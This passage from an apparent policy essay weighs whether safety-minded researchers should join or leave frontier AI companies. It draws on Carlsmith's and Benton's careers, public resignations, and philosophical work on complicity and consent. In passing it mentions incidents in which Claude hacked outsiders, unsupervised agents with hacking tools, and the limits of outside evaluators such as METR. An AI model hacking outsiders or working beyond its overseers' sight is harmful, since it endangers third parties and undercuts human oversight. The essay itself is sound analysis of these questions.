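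A policy employee adds almost nothing to capabilities directly, but may help the company win lighter regulation and move faster. They can also do a lot for safety. If someone at Anthropic had persuaded it to protect more state law in the federal bill it drafted in 2026, that could have mattered more than a year of most people's research. But policy staff also make the company look responsible to lawmakers, and 80,000 Hours warns that they are in effect helping it write rules for itself and its competitors. Whether a policy employee does good therefore depends heavily on what the company wants. A lobbyist probably can't do good at a company that should not exist, although a security engineer there can, by stopping thieves from copying a model.

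An employee can also move to a different job at the same company, as some of Anthropic's capabilities researchers did in November. For a worried employee, moving to safety work may be better than quitting or carrying on in the same job.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic and Benton left it

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power and how people might align them. He thought this background suited him to the job and that the document would matter more as models became superhuman. He also wanted to learn how his fairly abstract ideas about alignment would work in practice.

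Carlsmith himself raised a serious objection to the job. If the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, writing better instructions won't help much. It is easy to tell a model not to take over the world but hard to get it to obey. He gave this argument some weight but thought the work was worth trying.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like that of his new employer, Anthropic, would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In a wiser world, he wrote, none of them would be allowed to try. The only kind of viable justification he could see was that someone else might build it anyway. He thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

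He joined because he believed a frontier company could do valuable things that others couldn't, such as studying frightening behavior in the newest models and telling the public about it. He also thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do them, though he was wary of relying on it to do so if that would cripple its business. Before he started, he and the company agreed that he could publish freely on everything except his own work there, which needs its approval. He would see losing the chance to write in public as a strong reason to leave, but thought he was more likely to leave for a better opportunity.

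Joe Benton, by contrast, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He writes that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He is optimistic that people can build the technical tools for this, but he thinks political will is missing, along with legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together.

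He doubts that the political will can develop while outsiders can't see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion, without the public ever finding out. He hopes to show at METR that independent checks are possible, which would change companies' incentives. He also wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks.

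Carlsmith and Benton agree on more of the facts than their careers suggest. Both think AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and both want some way to restrain its development. They disagree about how much a well-meaning company can do under competition. Carlsmith expected Anthropic to take useful steps that its rivals would not. Benton, who had worked there, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

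They also differ on where someone can best work for restraint. Carlsmith was not convinced that working from outside was generally better, because a company can share credible evidence of danger, show others how to test for it and support regulation. Benton thinks the public needs independent confirmation. Neither was replying to the other, and Carlsmith wrote ten months earlier, before the worst incidents.

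Much of the difference comes from their jobs, so both men could be right about their own careers. Only someone at Anthropic can write Claude's instructions, and an independent check on Anthropic has to come from outside the company.

Replaceability favors Benton's choice, at least slightly. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said in May that METR was "desperately trying to find people". Anthropic can offer high pay and shares that METR can't match, so METR would probably struggle more than Anthropic to find a substitute for a researcher. But outside work has limits, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

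Todd thinks much of the disagreement over frontier jobs comes from different estimates of the chance of doom. People who consider alignment hopeless see little point in working at the companies, while people who expect humanity to survive see many chances to improve the odds. This explains some of the disagreement. But Coxon and Evan Hubinger both take the danger very seriously, and so do Benton and Carlsmith, yet each pair made different choices, so they must disagree partly about what an individual can achieve.

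### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes voice more effective. But if the people who care most leave first, the organization loses its best critics.

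Hirschman also noticed a trap that closely resembles the endgame argument. When an organization does public harm, some members stay because they think it would do even more harm without them. The worse the organization gets, the more strongly they feel they have to stay, so they may never leave.

Hirschman's account also implies that a company has little reason to fear losing a researcher it can replace in a week. If a researcher's work does little harm because anyone could do it, then the researcher's threat to quit won't change much either. A pretraining researcher whom the company can't easily replace has much more bargaining power, but is less able to excuse the work by saying that someone else would do it.

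Employees have the most power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, alleging that he had not been honest with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days, with most of the board replaced. The example is discouraging for anyone who hopes employees will restrain a company, because these employees defeated the board that was supposed to do so. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through.

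Employees who raised concerns from inside have had some smaller successes. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments" after they objected to the company's political activities. The July 2026 letter on pacing had much wider support, and two months later the heads of several companies were calling for a slowdown. But Lichtenberg notes that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is hard to count the letter as employees dissenting from their leaders.

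If a manager quietly postpones a release because a researcher objected, outsiders may never know, whereas a resignation can make the news. The public record therefore probably understates what people achieve by staying. For the same reason, people who stay can claim successes that outsiders can't check.

### What public resignations have changed

| Who left | When | Views of the resignation post | What followed |
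|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | – | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in May |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | OpenAI dissolved his team and set up a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Little political response |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days | Politicians in the US and Britain responded within about two days |

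Kokotajlo's departure is the one most clearly connected to a specific change. OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' equity unless they promised not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. After reporters exposed the terms, OpenAI stopped the practice and released former employees from the promise. This let people who knew about safety problems talk about them, though it did not make OpenAI's models safer.

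He then founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts would have been hard to publish from inside OpenAI. His example suggests that what someone does after resigning can matter more than the resignation.

Leike had helped lead OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but reportedly didn't provide it. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced its safety committee, with Altman as a member. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue his research. His exit seems to have moved safety work from one company to another without bringing about the changes he had wanted at OpenAI. This fits Hirschman's warning about losing the best critics, though OpenAI apparently hadn't given those critics what they needed while they were there.

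Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart with similar warnings, but Coxon's reached about a hundred times as many people. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By the time Coxon left, public opinion had turned against data centers, so more people were ready to listen. He also discusses "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right. Because a warning's reach depends partly on timing and repetition, an employee planning a public resignation can't count on the response that Coxon got.

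The response was unusually broad. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But it is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies drew even more attention to the risk that week.

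Coxon also had help from people who stayed. He had been at Anthropic only a short time, so Hubinger's public agreement mattered, and The Next Web mentioned it alongside the resignation in a short summary. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had left Anthropic, nobody inside could have confirmed them. Resignations may therefore be most effective when some of the worried people stay.

### Pay, shares and friends

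Frontier companies usually pay part of a salary in shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough. 80,000 Hours reports that some people find it hard to leave when they think they should, a problem known as "golden handcuffs". It advises employees to avoid depending on the income, so they can always afford to quit.

Owning shares can also distort the judgment of a researcher who plans to stay. A safety researcher who recommends delaying a profitable model loses money if the delay lowers the company's value. Carlsmith recognized this conflict but decided to accept his shares for the time being. He said he wanted to donate some of the money, but also cared about his own security and freedom and about helping his family. He said he might give the shares up later if his role or his view of the conflict changed.

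Pledging shares to charity does not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an employee pledges $1 million in shares and the company adds $3 million in matching shares. If the share price halves, the charities lose $2 million. Someone who cares deeply about those charities might be more reluctant to hurt the company than someone who wanted the money for a house.

Some Anthropic staff think that colleagues and status bias them more than shares do. They may be right, and that bias would be harder to fix. MacAskill worried that people who took lucrative jobs to do good would pick up their colleagues' values, and suggested that they declare their intentions publicly so that changing course would be embarrassing. Todd recommends having close friends who will challenge you, and writing down in advance what you would do if the company behaved badly. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep friends whose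 incomes don't depend on the company's success.

Todd adds that people should be suspicious when they conclude that the most useful thing they can do is take a well-paid job at a famous company. His organization, 80,000 Hours, still advises overall that a safety role at a frontier company can be someone's best option. It recommends against roles that mainly make models more capable or the company more successful, unless a person trusts the leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it. 80,000 Hours now also tells people at these companies that their influence "may disappear soon". That could be a reason to stay and use that influence or to leave and speak out, and two of the organization's three examples from OpenAI are people who left.

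People outside the companies also have friendships and reputations to protect. A safety researcher whose friends all condemn Anthropic may find it hard to admit that working there would do some good. Evaluators often know the people they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff would be too close to Anthropic to meet the standard for financial auditors, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

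Benton brings some of these ties with him, since Hubinger used to be his manager, but he also knows from experience where to look for problems. METR can keep that knowledge and reduce the conflict of interest by having someone without such ties review the work, as it did for one team member in November.

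## Can taking part be wrong even if it lowers the risk?

George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

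The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Utilitarians judge an action by how much well-being it produces overall, so they would say George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. By the endgame argument, a worried AI researcher should take part in frontier development for much the same reason. Williams thought this comparison of outcomes left out something important even if every prediction in it was correct.

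It leaves out the difference between what George does and what other people do. Under a doctrine that Williams called negative responsibility, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. By that standard, if the other chemist develops a new nerve gas, George shares the responsibility because he could have taken the job and worked more slowly. Williams thought this made George responsible for too much, since the nerve gas would be the other man's work.

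*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, points out that Williams put more emphasis on integrity. By integrity he meant living by the commitments that make someone the person they are. A utilitarian can count George's distress at working on weapons against the job, but a high enough salary could make up for it. Williams thought people could not treat their deepest convictions this way and still really hold them. George would have to set aside his opposition to chemical weapons just because someone else was enthusiastic about them.

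Williams accepted that people may sometimes have to act against their principles. In his other example, a traveler named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should, but he objected to a theory that made the answer look obvious.

How closely an AI researcher resembles George depends on the researcher's beliefs. Someone who thinks careful companies should build superintelligence can work at Anthropic without acting against their convictions. Joe Carlsmith is closer to George, because he thinks a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence. But he joined Anthropic to help write instructions for Claude's behavior, which is more like writing safety rules for George's laboratory than developing its weapons.

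### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, examined this excuse in a 1975 paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The paper opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

Glover thought that people use this excuse too freely, partly because they treat very small harms as no harm at all. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit could claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even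 though no victim could detect that fraction. The same applies to the pretraining researcher in the previous section, whose work brought dangerous AI forward by about eleven hours and so slightly increased the danger to everyone.

People also overlook how their choices affect other people's. An action that seems to make no difference can still matter by starting what Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) calls a spiral. When one chemist refuses to work on weapons, the next may find it easier to refuse. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A spiral can also encourage people to take part, because each respected safety researcher who joins a frontier company makes joining look more acceptable to the next.

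These replies may not be enough to defend George, whose refusal would put a keener chemist in the laboratory. Glover discussed Williams's argument under the heading "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who urged people to make sure that lies did not enter the world through them. An absolute version of the principle would require people to stay out of a wrong even when taking part would prevent a disaster. Anyone who defends a weaker version has to explain how much harm to others a person may allow in order to keep clean hands. George's clear conscience would not help anyone the weapons killed, and Glover suspected that people who appeal to clean hands care too much about their own virtue.

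Glover's objection is convincing if George's prediction is right, and Williams designed the example so that it is. A researcher at a frontier company has only a forecast, which often comes from colleagues who compete with the people it describes. Acting on the forecast can also help make it true. Suppose a weapons laboratory has ten posts, and ten reluctant chemists each take one to keep out someone keener. The laboratory is now fully staffed, but it might never have found ten keen chemists who were as good.

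Carlsmith notes in a footnote to his account of joining Anthropic that other people may reason much as he does, so perhaps he should ask which policy would be best for all of them. He also asks separately whether working for a harmful institution is morally permissible even when working there does good on balance. He doesn't try to settle either question in full, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to work on safety at Anthropic.

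### Two accounts of complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others also bring about. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of bombers started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people. There were so many planes that no single crew made a noticeable difference. Kutz thinks the airmen were still accountable for the deaths, even though none of them would be if each were judged only by his own effect. On his account, people are accountable for the harm a group causes when they intentionally take part in what the group is doing, however little they add to it.

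If Kutz is right, a pretraining researcher is accountable for what Anthropic's models do even if someone identical would have filled the job. Safety researchers probably are too, because most of them also intend the company to build and release frontier models, with better safeguards. But someone can be accountable for a harm without having been wrong to take part. A fire crew that floods one house to save a street owes the owner an explanation and perhaps some help, even though it did the right thing. So Kutz's account doesn't show that employees should leave.

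Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin pay more attention to the differences between participants. One of the main cases in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid agencies fed and treated refugees there, but the people who had organized the killings controlled the camps and used the aid to regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out, while other agencies stayed.

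Lepora and Goodin think aid workers could be complicit without sharing the killers' aims, because knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough. But they treat complicity as a matter of degree. How much someone has to answer for depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they contribute to it, what they know, and how far they share the wrongdoers' purpose. Lepora and Goodin also think other considerations can outweigh complicity, so an aid worker who stayed could have been complicit and still have done the right thing.

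To apply this to Anthropic, we need to specify what it is supposedly doing wrong. Critics would say it is recklessly exposing everyone to a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's defenders deny this, but we can suppose for the moment that the critics are right.

| Factor | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Exposing everyone to a risk of catastrophe | The same |
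| Contribution | Creates the abilities that make a model dangerous | Reduces the danger, but may make models easier to sell and the company easier to trust |
| Knowledge | Knows what colleagues have said about the risk | Often knows more, from studying how models fail |
| Shared purpose | Tries to make models more capable, though not to cause harm | Often wants slower development, but may also want the company to win |

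The two researchers differ most in what they contribute, because a company needs pretraining to build a dangerous model but doesn't need safety researchers. The safety researcher contributes to the wrong mostly through side effects, such as reassuring customers or recruits who would otherwise have stayed away.

Knowing about the danger counts slightly against the safety researcher, who has usually seen more evidence of it. But few people at Anthropic could claim not to know about it after Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction. Their candor angered the computer scientist Cal Newport, who complained in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that they had described building a kind of weapon of mass destruction and had then declared no interest in stopping. The complaint about not wanting to stop is unfair to Marks, who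 had written that many staff desperately wanted to slow down. The complaint about building such a weapon is harder to answer, because someone who believes there is a 10% chance that their product will kill everyone needs a much better justification for building it than someone who thinks it is harmless.

You can't always tell from a person's job title how much they share the race's purpose. A safety researcher who wants Anthropic to beat OpenAI to superintelligence shares more of it than a pretraining researcher who would vote to end the race tomorrow. But the pretraining researcher would still spend each day working on what they want to stop, which is close to George's predicament.

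On this account, the pretraining researcher usually has more to justify than a safety researcher does, and fewer ways to justify it. Their main defense is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so if the company's case fails, theirs almost certainly does too. A safety researcher can also point to the good their own work does, as an aid worker in Zaire could point to the patients they helped. That defense would work even at a company that shouldn't exist, provided the work removed more danger than it helped the company create.

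Some philosophers think that a person can be right to do something and still be guilty of a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes the usual version of the problem as whether political leaders should violate deep moral constraints to save their communities from disaster. The way some people at Anthropic talk about their work fits this idea better than it fits a claim to innocence. But a president who authorizes something terrible in an emergency acts for people who elected him and can remove him, while almost nobody affected by Anthropic's decisions can choose or remove its executives.

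### Risk without consent

A company could lower the total risk of catastrophe and still wrong people by exposing them to a danger they never agreed to. Carlsmith objects to any private company having the power to endanger everyone alive and supports efforts to prevent this. He also wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

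In the invented example used earlier, the careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17% by staying in the race, before counting acceleration. Its rivals' systems account for 14 of those 17 percentage points. Its own systems account for the other 3, because it has a 30% chance of being first and a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is. If it had left, its own systems would have posed no risk. The objection is that by staying, the company itself endangers people's lives without asking them, even though it makes them safer overall.

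Nobody can require consent for every risk, however, because almost everything people do endangers someone. A driver who passes a pedestrian exposes them to a tiny chance of death without asking. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving comes reasonably close to meeting this condition, since most people benefit from roads, drivers endanger one another, and the law makes them take a test and carry insurance.

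Frontier AI does much worse by Hansson's standard. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder and can expect far less of the profit. The farmer doesn't endanger the shareholder in return, and no insurance could compensate the dead. The size of the risk also matters, and few people would accept a road system with even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Getting every living person's consent is impossible, so the realistic demand is for some kind of public authority. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 open letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and "strong public buy-in". When a reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said he supported the right kind of global ban, but wanted to think through how much public support a safe technology should need beyond what ordinary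 democratic decisions require. This is a hard question, because Congress can act only on behalf of Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk.

### Who should set the pace?

Nate Soares, posting as So8res on November 19, left open whether it is moral to build superintelligence on the grounds that others would build it less safely, and whether earning billions of dollars from it changes the answer. But he was confident that anyone who does so has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything they can to change the circumstances.

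This argument is difficult for Anthropic to dismiss because it starts from the company's own excuse. If the race is the only thing that makes building superintelligence acceptable, the people building it should be trying harder than anyone to end the race. If they make little effort to do so, others have a reason to doubt their claim that they have no choice.

Soares thinks that Anthropic's leaders do not behave as their stated beliefs require. His example is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Jacob Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon almost immediately disavowed. A leader trying to change the circumstances would presumably have said yes.

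One evasive answer doesn't show what a company is doing, and Amodei had told CNN that month that he largely agreed with Coxon. Eleven days after Soares's post, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model and proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development. Hardly anyone could meet the standard of doing "everything in your power" either, since it might require the company to close in protest. A milder test is whether Anthropic asks governments for rules as strong as its own warnings imply.

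Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, is more concerned with who makes the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects to letting the AI industry design its own regulation. He points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

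Karpf uses embedded evaluators as his main example. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs there. The arrangement reminds him more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, than of bank supervision.

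METR's evaluators avoid part of this problem because METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei believes the industry should regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. But Karpf's objection would hold even if all of Amodei's proposals were wise, because people can reasonably object to one executive having so much say over a risk to their lives.

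### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its image as a safety company to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to amass power. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The share sale went ahead and raised a record sum of over $81 billion.

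The center published its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), alongside the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the announcement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The dropped commitments are a matter of record. The lobbying charge is partly right, since Anthropic did get California's SB 1047 weakened, but it leaves out the company's support for SB 53.

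The signatories include Kutz, Soares and several prominent moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. They also include the founder of the protest group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can't all be objecting to the pace of Anthropic's work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said they all see a danger in a company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good". Zarkesh described much the same danger a week later. A few signatories have their own commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

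"Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is dangerous or that it is no safer than its rivals. Many people at Anthropic would accept that it is dangerous, since Hubinger says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The signatories don't claim that it is no safer than its rivals. As Mowshowitz puts it, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The signatories therefore haven't refuted the endgame argument, which requires only that Anthropic be safer than whoever would replace it.

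The accusation about branding is more damaging, because people can't consent or object to a risk they misunderstand. Anthropic's staff have been unusually frank about extinction, but the company also gave Congress an overly reassuring explanation of the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Still, if critics single out Anthropic, the company that talks most about the danger, its competitors have a reason to talk about it less.

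### Replies from the defenders

Abstaining also leaves people facing risks they never agreed to. In the invented example, they would face a 20% risk from the other companies if Anthropic left. Doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking, because almost anyone would agree to an operation that improved their chance of surviving. Likewise, if Anthropic's presence makes everyone safer, nearly everyone would have reason to agree to it.

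This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the lack of consent is enough to make taking part wrong, but the comparison with a doctor is imperfect. The doctor can't ask an unconscious patient, whereas Anthropic can put the choice to governments, which could choose something the company can't offer, such as stopping all the developers at once. A medical board has also checked that the doctor is competent, while the judgment that Anthropic makes people safer comes largely from Anthropic.

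Defenders can also point to the benefits of AI, which a comparison of catastrophic risks leaves out. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, having it a year sooner would save about as many lives as would be lost on average from an extra 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk, counting only people alive now. A 10% risk would then be worth taking only to avoid a delay of about 14 years or more. The benefits are large enough to count against a very long pause, but far too small to justify a 10% risk for the sake of having AI a year or two sooner.

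Carlsmith calls the benefits serious but does not think they currently justify the risk of any company developing superintelligence. Newport thinks people could have most of the benefits without superintelligence. He traces the danger to agents that run for days with hacking tools, few limits and no supervision, and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these with almost no effect on projected revenue. That is probably too optimistic, because both companies value agents that can work for long periods without help. The benefits also raise the problem of consent again, because someone dying of cancer might gladly accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and a company has no right to choose between them.

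The defenders' most promising reply is that a company can compete while asking for public rules that would bind it. If Congress set limits on how fast companies could develop AI, Anthropic would no longer be deciding alone how much danger to impose on other people. Asking for such rules would also partly meet the duty Soares describes, as long as the rules were strong enough to matter.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill helps test this reply because it shows what the company asked for in private. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, defended the draft in October, writing that it put ideas Anthropic had already published into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices working on the issue. He wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working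 out whether they could become law.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Congress will treat a draft bill as what the company is asking for. By starting with a compromise, Anthropic had signaled that it would be roughly satisfied with one. Most companies would lose only money by asking for too little. Anthropic believes its industry is endangering people who never agreed to the risk, so it has a much stronger reason to start by asking for more. The draft would also have overridden state laws that provide some of the little public control Americans already have over AI.

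## How can the claims be tested, and would those who stay know when to leave?

Nobody can observe the world in which Anthropic never existed, so nobody can measure how much risk the company has added or removed. The outcome won't settle the question either. In the invented example, the careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%, which raises the chance of getting through safely from 80% to 83%. Those chances are so close that a safe outcome would be almost no evidence that the company helped.

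People can also move their deadlines. Someone who said in 2024 that the next two years would decide everything can say so again in 2026, and may be sincere both times. But a missed deadline should make them less confident. Suppose someone is 70% sure that the window is short. If it is, there is an 80% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and if it isn't, there is a 10% chance. If 2029 arrives and people are still doing much of the research, their confidence should fall to about 34% by Bayes' rule. Someone who instead changes the date to 2031 and remains 70% sure has not counted the missed deadline as evidence against the idea.

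Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in its 2023 essay on safety. It wrote that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments had been wrong, "often laughably so". But it thought there was enough evidence to prepare for rapid progress.

Most of the people best placed to judge the argument gain from one answer. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that essay, objected that it never discussed the incentives of the company's founders, funders or staff, who would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Those incentives are much larger now that the company has sold shares to the public. Critics have incentives too. A writer whose readers expect warnings may lose some of them by concluding that Anthropic has helped, and a campaign group can raise money more easily against a villain. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more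 seriously* guesses that Anthropic's employees have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low. It also admits that, over years of arguing with them, presenting a "slam-dunk case" has been harder than expected.

Anthropic also controls much of the evidence. In his September essay, Amodei concedes that although the company publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

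### A test for each premise

Most of the argument's six premises still imply something that people could look for.

| Premise | What it predicts | What would count against it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next few years will largely settle the outcome | Dated forecasts of automated research hold, and early choices prove hard to undo | The dates pass, or governments reverse companies' choices without much trouble | Anyone, for public forecasts; evaluators, for progress inside companies |
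| A frontier company has influence that others lack | Rivals copy a costly practice within months | Rivals copy only cheap practices, or respond just as well to nonprofits and regulators | Evaluators who work inside several companies |
| The company will use its influence to lower the risk | It spends some of a lead on safety | It gets a clear lead and uses it to extend the lead | Evaluators who can see how it divides its computing power |
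| Taking part adds less risk than it removes | Rivals' plans change little after the company's releases | Rivals' records show that they sped up or cut testing in response | Rivals' staff, courts and, eventually, historians |
| The same people and money could not do more good elsewhere | People who leave for outside work achieve less than similar people who stay | Leavers' audits, laws or research reduce the risk more | Researchers who follow both groups for years |
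| No moral rule forbids taking part | Nothing directly, though people at risk might accept it once they understood it | A convincing moral argument, or informed people mostly refusing the risk | Anyone, for the argument; pollsters and citizens' assemblies, for consent |

Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period could be a good test of whether rivals copy a practice that requires them to give something up. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait by mid-2027 without a law requiring it, that will be better evidence for the race to the top than any number of published frameworks. If neither does, defenders could reply that six months was too short or the wait too new, so they should say now how long they would allow.

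It is harder to test whether a company uses its lead to work on safety. A company can move a hundred people to alignment work while its total research budget doubles, so an outsider needs to see what share of computing power goes to each kind of work before and after the company takes the lead. Anthropic stopped METR's attempt to check this.

The comparison with rivals' plans is the most important test but the least practical, because it would require OpenAI to open its records to people asking about Anthropic. For now, the nearest substitute is to compare what companies do with what they promised. Outsiders can then judge a company by a standard it chose for itself before it knew how hard the promise would be to keep.

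### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises of this kind in its charter, first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it (text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies). OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, as quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026).

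This is an exit condition, a fact named in advance that would make a company stop or a person leave. It even includes a probability and a period of time. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how likely it was to succeed. Anthropic became an obvious candidate after some of OpenAI's researchers left to start it, but OpenAI could always answer that Anthropic wasn't close enough or that its values were different.

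In November 2023, after firing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging the two companies, and he declined, according to news reports at the time. The board was trying to rescue a company in crisis, so it was not invoking the charter clause.

In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that leave out its promise to step aside. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, an article reposted by Index.vn, calls the change on competition a 180-degree shift. Omitting a promise is less clear than withdrawing it, but Euronews took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

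OpenAI's promise disappeared at about the time when keeping it might have begun to require a sacrifice. The company was then aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, just under two years away. An automated researcher is not necessarily AGI, but it is close enough that the two-year trigger was starting to matter. The leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so if OpenAI expected to be near success itself, it would have had to expect the same of Anthropic.

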